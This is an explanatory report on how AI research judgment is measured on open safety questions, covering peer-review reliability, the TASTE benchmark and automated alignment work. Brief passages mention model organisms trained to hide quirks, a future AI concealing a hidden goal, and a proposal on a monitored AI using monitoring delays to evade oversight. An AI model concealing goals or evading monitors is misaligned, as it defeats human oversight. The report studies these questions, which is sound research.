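# Measuring research judgment in AI when experts themselves disagree

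## What research judgment is and why it is hard to test

Research judgment is skill at deciding which questions, proposals, arguments and results deserve effort or belief. A scientist uses it to choose a problem, referee a grant application, or guess whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. People who work on AI often call it research taste. They have begun to measure it in AI systems, largely because AI companies and government institutes hope to delegate some of their research to these systems, including research on the dangers of AI. Judgment about those dangers is especially hard to measure because many of the questions have no known answer, and the experts whose opinions might be used instead often disagree.

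Definitions of taste vary in how much they cover. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) gives one of the narrowest, an intuitive sense of which ideas might work. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) defines taste as judging which experiments are worth running before anyone knows their outcomes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes choosing problems and interpreting results. These skills need not go together. Someone who forecasts experiments accurately may still choose dull problems, so a good score on one part of research judgment is only weak evidence about the rest.

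### Judgment and execution

Execution in research means writing and fixing the code and running the experiments. *SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which good execution would not have made up for a mistake in judgment. An AI agent (a language model that carries out long tasks with software tools) had tested a small language model on programming problems, and the small model scored zero on three groups of them. The agent planned to repeat the test with a larger model, but the senior researcher told it to keep the small one and find suitable tasks. A later audit found that the scores were zero because the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text. The agent could have carried out its own plan without a single coding mistake and still produced a worthless result.

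Sun and colleagues turned 248 corrections of this kind, from 26 projects, into a test. Each item offers the agent's original plan and the human-corrected one. The best model chose the corrected plan 63.5% of the time, and researchers new to the projects chose it 73.4% of the time. Sun and colleagues kept mostly cases on which models had given varying answers, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary research.

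Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar split in whole projects. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other faults, the agents had rejected their own hypotheses based on small or artificial datasets and had presented weak negative results as real findings. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew the work was machine-written, but the pattern also appears in mathematics. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (2026) is a case study of an AI system that was very good at proofs. After several approaches had failed for the same structural reason, the system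 tried another variation instead of checking whether the obstacle was universal and could itself become a theorem.

An AI model can already show better judgment than experts on some research problems where every experiment returns a score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested judgment separately from coding. The model under study only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Human experts worked under the same arrangement. On a set of machine-learning tasks chosen to be easy to verify and give quick feedback, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempts to reach comparable scores (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). It is still in doubt whether models have good judgment in research where experiments return no score, or return one that nobody is sure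 how to interpret.

### Two open safety questions

An open safety question is a question about AI risk that nobody can yet answer by experiment or proof. Funders face such questions whenever they compare proposals. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a fund for alignment research, the study of how to build AI that does what people intend. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

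One of the 60 projects, from the non-profit LawZero, pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them, in language that people can inspect. Another, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. If the fund could have paid for only one, it would have had to judge which would do more to lower the risk from systems that do not exist yet. A reviewer can assess feasibility and the quality of a team, but the answer to that question depends on how future systems will fail, and nobody ever observes what an unfunded project would have achieved.

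Interpreting an experiment can be just as uncertain. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its tools for looking inside a model would expose a hidden goal in a future, far more capable system. It has no such system to test, so researchers train a small model to misbehave in a known way and check whether the tools find the misbehaviour. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies that biologists study. If the tools succeed, it is still unclear how much the developer has learned about the future system.

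In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a collection of small language models trained to have one of three harmless quirks, with up to seven training methods for each quirk. One of the tools, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. It revealed the quirk more readily in models that had kept more of their original general knowledge; the correlation was 0.76, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. How well the tool works thus seems to depend partly on how much the training damaged the model. A future system would probably acquire a hidden goal in some other way, and might try to conceal it. One expert can therefore reasonably see success on a small model as encouraging, while another sees it as an artefact of the training.

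Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call work of this sort "fuzzy". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has criteria that let people verify success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to grade. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if few could write down the rule. Fuzzy tasks are hard to grade when human judgment is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues think this is true of many tasks in alignment research. Because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, researchers have to measure substitutes, such as model organisms, and then judge how closely the substitutes resemble what they care about.

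### Why developers need an answer

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it expects that such a system could also do safety research. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of what the company's agents write. Kanke cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which looked at agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any company relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

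In an experiment at Anthropic, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale from 0, where the strong model does no better than its teacher, to 1, where it does as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude agents raised this to 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The agents' best method also produced no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Even so, Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for missing taste, and that the bottleneck could become evaluating ideas rather than proposing them. If so, someone would still need judgment to decide which results to believe.

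There are reasons to expect uneven progress. UK AISI thinks it is feasible to automate some parts of alignment research but sees obstacles that may prevent automating others. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. A laboratory that wants to delegate safety research to a model therefore has to decide whether it can rely on the model's judgment for each kind of decision, and success at tasks with checkable answers is not enough to show that it can.

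### Reliability and validity

Any test of judgment needs reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that would reappear with different raters. Validity is whether the test measures what its makers want it to measure.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, explain why agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right. They had chaired NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in a year when two committees separately reviewed the same sample of papers. They suggest imagining that both committees chose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but wrong. Inconsistency does imply error, because if a paper has a right verdict and two committees reach opposite ones, one committee is mistaken. Cortes and Lawrence add that where mistakes are unavoidable, some variety in them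 may be good, since judges who all make the same mistake will reject the same kind of paper every time.

Developers might train an AI judge, meaning a language model that rates or ranks research, on the first committee's decisions, and it might learn to count references. If they then tested it against the second committee, it would agree almost perfectly, and by that test it would have excellent research judgment. Measuring its agreement with more committees that have the same habits would not expose the fault. That would require outside evidence, such as whether the papers' results held up, and on an open safety question that evidence is missing.

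Low reliability causes a different problem. If experts' ratings mostly reflect who did the rating, even a model with perfect judgment would score poorly against them, so a low score can mean a bad model or bad labels. Validity is also a concern for other AI tests. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in *Measuring what matters* and found that very few evaluate capabilities rigorously.

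### Measures of agreement

The same ratings can show high or low agreement depending on the statistic used. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 proposals and each recommends 20. They agree on recommending 10 and rejecting 70, so their percentage agreement is 80%.

Chance agreement is the rate they would expect if each handed out 20 recommendations at random. They would both say yes to 0.2 × 0.2 of the proposals and both say no to 0.8 × 0.8, which makes 0.68 in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieve:

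kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa in this example is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Although the reviewers agreed 80% of the time, each rejected half of what the other wanted to fund. When reviewers pick the better of two proposals, random picks agree half the time, so 60% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.2.

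Correlation is better suited to scores than to yes-or-no verdicts. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If one reviewer gives three proposals 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the reviewers never give the same proposal the same score.

The intraclass correlation, the most direct measure of reliability, is the share of the variance in ratings (variance is the usual measure of spread) that comes from differences between the proposals. If differences between proposals contribute a variance of 2, and differences between raters of the same proposal contribute 3, the intraclass correlation is 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. One version counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently more generous than another. The three pairs of scores in the last example correlate perfectly, but their intraclass correlation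 by this version is only one third.

### Five answers

All these statistics compare judges with other judges, and researchers differ on what else a test of research judgment needs. Some accept expert opinion as the standard and measure how often a model prefers what experts prefer, as Baig, Joren and Benton do in *TASTE* with proposals for safety research. Others score judgment against later events: *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals that models write from the literature up to 2025 with the work that research communities published in 2026. Cooper and colleagues test how well models judge individual arguments, leaving aside the final verdict; a related method is to plant errors in a text and count how many the model finds. A more expensive approach is to let a model's judgment decide what somebody funds or investigates, then compare the results with those of human choices. A final view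 is that none of these methods is enough for open safety questions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a model may do well where people can check its work and still make mistakes that nobody notices where they cannot, which supports this view.

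## How far human reviewers agree and how well they predict impact

An AI's score on any of these tests is hard to interpret until human experts have done the same task. For papers and grant proposals, they often have, because conferences, journals and funders routinely ask several experts to judge the same work. In the cleanest design, which Cortes and Lawrence used at NeurIPS in 2014, two committees review the same submissions without any contact.

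### Two committees, one set of papers

Cortes and Lawrence randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and randomly divided the reviewers into two groups. Each group independently judged the chosen papers, with at least three reviewers and an area chair per paper. An area chair is a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and helps make the decision. In all, 166 papers completed the process.

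| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers (25.9%) and agreed on the other 74.1%. Two committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rates would have agreed on 61.3%, so kappa is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33. Raw agreement is a poor guide here because Committee 1 rejected 123 papers. A program that rejected everything would have matched it on those 123, exactly as many as Committee 2 did, but would have had a kappa of zero.

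Before the results came out, Cortes had guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers, Lawrence had guessed 20%, and the median forecast in a public prediction exercise was around 30%. The outcome still surprised the field, mainly because each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A different set of reviewers would therefore have replaced about half of the conference's papers, while random selection would have replaced three quarters. The estimate is rough because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the share that a second committee would accept again at between 38% and 64%. The area chairs also knew which papers were duplicates and may have favoured them slightly.

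NeurIPS grew more than fivefold over the following years, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues tested this in 2021 by repeating the experiment with 882 papers, this time without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% for random decisions at the same acceptance rate, a kappa of about 0.34. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Decisions were apparently about as noisy as before the conference grew.

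Two details of the design affect the measured disagreement in opposite directions. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Excluding them raises disagreement to 26.6%. Some authors also focused on answering whichever committee seemed friendlier, and for 50 papers they replied only to the one with the higher scores. This may have increased disagreement.

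Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Disagreement falls to 16.0% if an acceptance and a rejection count as consistent whenever an area chair had marked the decision as one that could go the other way. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts, so even three experts who all agree may not represent their field's view. Reviewers agreed even less about which papers needed an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only 3 in common.

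Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient, using the area chairs' notes on borderline papers and the choice of papers for talks.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement | Improvement over chance | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special notice | 3.1% | 5.8% | 8% | 88.8% |
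| All but the borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 20.3% | 25% | 63.2% |
| As actually decided | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35% | 50.6% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 29.4% | 35% | 42.7% |

Disagreement is lowest at the strictest threshold only because both committees would have rejected nearly everything. One would have picked 29 papers and the other 25, with 3 in common. Some of the low overlap may come from the criteria, since talks also have to interest a broad audience. But greater selectivity would reduce agreement even if the criteria stayed the same. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021) point out in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* that when many candidates compete for few places, a little noise in judging quality adds a lot of randomness to who gets in. Anyone who wanted experts to pick the few best research ideas from a large pool would face the same problem.

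### How much of a score reviewers share

Accept-or-reject verdicts hide how far apart the reviewers were, so Cortes and Lawrence also analysed the scores, which ran from 1 to 10. They modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

score = paper quality + reviewer offset + personal opinion

Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts. The first is paper quality, which is whatever the scores for a paper have in common. They call it objective quality, though it would also include any prejudice that all the reviewers shared. The second is the offset, which is how generous a reviewer is in general. The third is personal opinion, which is the remainder and reflects one reviewer's particular view of one paper. From about 6,000 scores, they estimated the variances of the three parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27.

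The organisers correct for each reviewer's generosity before they compare papers. The remaining variance in scores is 1.28 from paper quality and 1.27 from reviewers' opinions, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that about half of the variation is subjective. They saw support for this in the two committees' average scores, which had a correlation of 0.55, close to the 0.50 that their model gives as 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27).

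These two numbers measure different things. The 0.50 is the reliability of a single reviewer, while the 0.55 is a correlation between averages of about three reviewers, and averaging cancels out some of the personal opinion. With three reviewers, opinion contributes only a third of its variance, so the model implies a correlation between committees of

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The observed 0.55 has a standard error of 0.065, so it lies about three standard errors below that. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard way to convert between the reliability r of one rater and the reliability R of an average of n raters, also works in reverse:

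R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With R = 0.55 and n = 3, r is about 0.29. This is recalculated from the published figures and does not appear in Cortes and Lawrence. If it is right, less than a third of the variance in a single reviewer's score comes from anything an independent committee would also see in the paper. Cortes and Lawrence's simulation of the conference, which assumed that scores were half subjective, also overestimated agreement. It predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first accepted, but the real figure was about 50%. The sample is small enough for chance to explain that gap.

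Discussion may explain why reviewers on the same committee looked so much more alike. Reviewers of a paper read each other's comments and can change their scores. If the 6,000 scores include such changes, the model's estimate of paper quality would include agreement reached in discussion. An area chair who picked like-minded reviewers would have the same effect. If such influences account for the whole gap, about 0.94 of the 1.28 is common to both committees and 0.34 belongs to one committee only. The share of a single score that reviewers in general have in common is then 0.94 / 2.55, or 0.37, which is somewhat better than 0.29 but still well short of half.

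Discussion can make the members of a panel agree with each other without making different panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports on mock panels that scored applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels.

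At NeurIPS, discussion among reviewers did not reduce agreement between committees. In 2014 the correlation between committees seems to have recovered a little during discussion, and in 2021 it rose from 0.575 to 0.586. The 0.575 can be used to estimate the reliability of a single reviewer, because the reviewers had not yet influenced one another. If each committee had three reviewers, that reliability was about 0.31, close to the recalculated figure for 2014.

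### Journals and grants

Journal reviewers agree about as well as conference reviewers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34 for a single review and an average kappa of 0.17. True agreement may well be lower, because larger studies reported less of it, which suggests that small studies tended to be published only when they found high agreement. Average reliability falls to 0.23 under a method that gives large studies more weight. However, the reliability averages are also biased downward, because Bornmann and colleagues squared the correlation between reviewers for 9 of the 44 underlying coefficients, although that correlation is already an estimate of reliability.

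*Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, a German medical journal, may be an exception. According to *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, the journal's reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection, and the usual kappa understates agreement among journal reviewers. Kappa can indeed be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. But the NeurIPS correlations, which do not depend on kappa, are also low.

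*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of grant review, covering 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. The funders used three to five reviewers per application, but would need 8 to 14 independent reviewers for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues had no duplicate panels to compare, and note that such experiments are usually too expensive for funders. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) had earlier found a reliability of 0.26 across 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund, in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*.

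The lowest figures come from the NIH. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 412 scientists scored 48 proposals, giving each proposal about 26 reviews instead of the usual three. Forscher and colleagues estimated that the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. For significance, the criterion closest to research taste, it would take 17 or more. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because anyone can count publications and past grants, which gives consistent answers whether or not it identifies good science.

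In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications and found no agreement. An application's outcome appeared to depend more on its reviewer than on the proposed research.

The table puts these results on one scale. An asterisk marks values calculated from published figures with the Spearman–Brown formula.

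| Source | Work under review | Reliability of one review |
|---|---|---|
| Cortes and Lawrence | NeurIPS 2014 papers | 0.29* |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | NeurIPS 2021 papers | 0.31* |
| Bornmann and colleagues | Journal manuscripts | 0.23 to 0.34 |
| Mutz and colleagues | Austrian grant proposals | 0.26 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Norwegian grant applications | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Forscher and colleagues | NIH proposals, half of them in a version first turned down | 0.08* |
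| Pier and colleagues | NIH applications, all funded | 0 |

### Comparing only strong applications

The NIH had funded all 25 applications in the mock review by Pier and colleagues, some of them after a revision. This matters because reliability depends on the applications as well as the reviewers. If the weak applications are missing (range restriction), the rest differ less from one another while the reviewers' disagreements stay the same size, so reliability falls.

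Suppose the quality of all applications to a funder has a variance of 1, and the reviewers' personal opinions add a variance of 2. The reliability of one review is then 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33. If quality follows a bell curve, its variance among the best fifth of applications is about 0.22, so the reliability within that group falls to 0.22 / (0.22 + 2), or 0.10, even though the reviewers are just as good as before.

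Small samples can also produce an estimate of zero when the true reliability is higher. The usual methods return zero whenever the average scores of different applications vary no more than reviewers' disagreements alone would produce, which can easily happen with two or three reviewers per application. The data from the mock review are compatible with a reliability of up to 0.14. Across complete sets of applications to the NIH and to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, estimates of reliability exceed 0.6. A reliability of 0.6 for the average of three reviewers' scores corresponds to about 0.33 for a single reviewer, which would put the NIH level with journals and conferences.

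The Norwegian data contain a case of range restriction. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam, a health funder, disagreed least. Their scores lay on average 0.54 points from the application's mean on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.00 points at the Kavli Trust. Yet a single review was less reliable at Dam (0.18) than at Kavli (0.26), because Dam's scores were bunched together and Kavli's were spread out. Range restriction may also help explain some reports of unusually good agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes very high agreement among experts on a European funding scheme, and links it in part to the high quality of the proposals. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree closely even if they can't tell which proposals are better.

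Range restriction therefore refutes the claim that grant review is a lottery from start to finish. The low figure from Forscher and colleagues needs the same correction, since the NIH eventually funded revised versions of all the rejected proposals in that study. But the correction does not help a funder who has to choose among good applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* applied a hypothetical funding threshold to pairs of reviewers and found that they agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Some of that gap arises because most applications fall below a strict threshold, so reviewers will often agree on rejections by chance, but the funder still has to choose among the best applications. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment fund faced this choice when its expert reviewers selected from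 the shortlisted proposals.

### Predicting citations

Disagreement among reviewers would matter less if their average scores still predicted which papers became important. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the papers had been cited. Citations are a crude measure of importance, but they are independent of the original reviewers' opinions. Among the 414 accepted papers, quality scores had a correlation of 0.051 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

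Srinivasan and Morgenstern think that the correlation of 0.051 for accepted papers is probably another effect of restricted range. In a rough calculation, if scores and citations had a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, both followed bell curves, and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.22 among rejected papers, as observed, and about 0.15 among accepted ones. Selection alone can therefore make reviewers seem better at judging weak papers than strong ones. It does not fully explain the result, since 0.15 is still two standard errors above the observed 0.051. Pooling all the papers would not resolve this, because acceptance itself brings a paper readers and citations.

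Other ratings by the same reviewers predicted citations better. For accepted papers, answers to a yes-or-no question about potential impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects clear writing, which also attracts citations. If so, any judge, human or AI, could predict citations fairly well by rewarding clarity, without assessing the ideas.

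Two studies of NIH grants reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In a 2015 study reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Li and Agha followed 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. Reviewers therefore seem to have noticed something about the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

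Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined funded grants with percentile scores of 20 or better (lower is better). The Scientist's *NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success* quotes them as saying that many projects with relatively poor scores were very productive, and some with outstanding scores were not. Li and Agha also studied only funded grants, although The Scientist, in contrasting the two studies, says that Li and Agha's covered all proposals. They excluded unfunded applicants deliberately, because funding itself makes a laboratory more productive and would have distorted the comparison.

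Both findings can be true. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample led to 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 44, while the standard deviation was 574. That difference is clear across more than a hundred thousand grants, but it is nearly useless for predicting which of two good proposals will do better. The trend is even harder to see when only the best scores are compared, although Li and Agha found it particularly steep there. Neither study can show how the rejected applications would have fared with funding, which we would need to know to judge the NIH's choices as a whole.

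### A baseline for AI

These reliabilities can be converted into rates of agreement, which can also be used to score an AI. If a single review has a reliability of 0.3, close to both NeurIPS figures, and scores are normally distributed, two reviewers choosing the better of two random submissions will agree about 60% of the time. One reviewer will agree with the average of three colleagues about 63% of the time, and two committees of three will agree with each other about 69% of the time. A model that matched a three-person panel on 63% of pairs would therefore do as well as one more reviewer. A model whose scores had a correlation of 0.1 with citations among accepted papers would predict citations better than the quality scores that NeurIPS reviewers gave in 2014, though not better than their confidence ratings.

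These baselines are for machine-learning papers, and researchers working on open safety questions may agree more or less often. Any comparison also has to test people and models on the same pool of work. In the earlier grant-funder example, two equally good reviewers would agree on about 61% of pairs from the whole pool but only about 53% of pairs from the best fifth. A model tested on all applications could therefore appear to beat experts tested on finalists, even if its judgment were no better.

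## Scoring an AI by its agreement with experts

Expert ratings are noisy, but where no experiment or proof can settle a question, there may be nothing better to test a model against. Baig and colleagues hold that for the hardest tasks to verify, "we have to use human judgment as ground truth". Because experts disagree, they score models on the cases where experts agree. This assumes, first, that some disagreement is noise, such as misreading, that a careful procedure can remove, and second, that the remaining judgments track quality. A practical argument for the approach needs only the first assumption. A model that predicts what experts would say could stand in for their feedback during a project, even if the experts are sometimes wrong.

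### From Delphi to paired discussion

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early procedure of this kind, the Delphi method, in 1963. They had asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Each expert answered a questionnaire alone and gave reasons. Over several rounds, the organisers shared information from the answers without names, and each expert revised the estimate in private. The organisers kept the experts apart to stop them from deferring to the most senior or insistent among them. The estimates moved much closer together, but nobody could check them, so the experts might have converged on a wrong number.

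The IDEA protocol, which Victoria Hemming and colleagues set out in a 2018 guide, keeps the private estimates but lets the experts talk. Its name gives the steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and makes a first estimate, usually with a range and a level of confidence.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the experts clear up ambiguous wording and exchange evidence.
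3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate, with no obligation to agree.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator averages the second estimates.

Discussion seems to improve accuracy on questions with known answers. In 2018, Joaquín Navajas and colleagues found that combining the conclusions of a few small, separate debates gave more accurate answers than averaging the answers of a large crowd. On open safety questions, researchers can only check whether discussion brings an expert's views closer to those of other experts.

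### Building TASTE

TASTE (the AI Safety Taste Evaluation), which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, uses a procedure close to IDEA but without the averaging. Each label is one researcher's preference between two proposals.

A language model wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme, which runs four-month safety projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Graders built on the same model cut each set of 80 to 20. A Claude agent then chose three from each set, with some human feedback, favouring those that resembled the human-written proposals. This produced 135 short proposals for 45 questions. One would test whether a monitored AI system can use side effects of the monitoring, such as delays, to work out how to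 evade it.

Ten safety researchers rated the proposals, four to each question. Each first worked alone, scoring three proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and reporting weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their own scores. The two pairs never discussed that question with each other, so each could serve as held-out raters for the other. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the other pair's preferences.

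| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% for all first impressions to 68% for strongly held preferences after discussion. Across all preferences, however, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among strongly held preferences it rose from 59% to 68%, but with 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, the rise could be chance. Averaging each confident first score with the discussion partner's gave 57% agreement. Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion added something that averaging did not, but those samples were just as small.

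For the final test, Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart. This raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals answering the same question. They also paired proposals that answered different questions, which gave many more pairs, 166 in all. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In 74 of those pairs, the proposals answer different questions.

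For many of these pairs, no held-out researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues simulated the human score. Suppose the researcher who set the label gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. The simulation randomly picks one of the two held-out raters for A's question and takes that person's score for A, then does the same for B. If A's score is higher, the simulated expert agrees with the label. Ties don't count. This gave 77% agreement on 85 pairs, and the other seven pairs produced only ties.

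The 77% is an estimate of what experts would score, since none of them took the test. Baig and colleagues think it is slightly too low, because two people may use the five-point scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which pairs the cap removed, and removing pairs at random could have given anything from 70% to 82%. Baig and colleagues also justify their filters by the agreement those filters produce in the same ratings, so a new group of researchers might agree less.

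### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Each model read the researchers' scoring guide and two proposals, then gave the probability that a particular researcher had preferred the first. Scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5, with an average of 52%. Newer models were not clearly better. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%. With longer reasoning, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when comparing two proposals and from 46% to 58% when scoring them one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

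Progress looks very different where experiments return a score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Opus 5.5, which beat their human experts, is newer than any model in the TASTE comparison, so the two results don't show that the same model has good taste in one setting and poor taste in the other.

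Some of the models' errors came from sensitivity to the order of the two proposals. Swapping them changed the least consistent model's probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. Fable 5's changed by 4 points, no more than when it answered the identical question twice. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score lower.

The models also gave too much weight to the question behind the proposals. Researchers and models had the same scoring guide, with the instruction to judge an idea on its merits regardless of how well it answered the question. On the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. Hiding the question improved five leading models by an average of 17 points. This looks more like a failure to follow the guide than a lack of taste,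 and a user who wanted the question answered might prefer the models' choices.

Another error is closer to a difference in taste. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The models' novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own. Their importance ratings closely matched the models' own preferences but only weakly matched the researchers'. The novelty ratings apparently captured something the researchers valued, but the models gave it little weight when choosing between proposals.

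### What 92 pairs can show

Fable 5's 60% amounts to about 55 correct pairs, where tossing a coin would average 46. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of a guesser's score would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points

About 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%, which is almost exactly the range Baig and colleagues found. The ranking of the 19 models therefore means very little, although Fable 5 improved steadily with more reasoning, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

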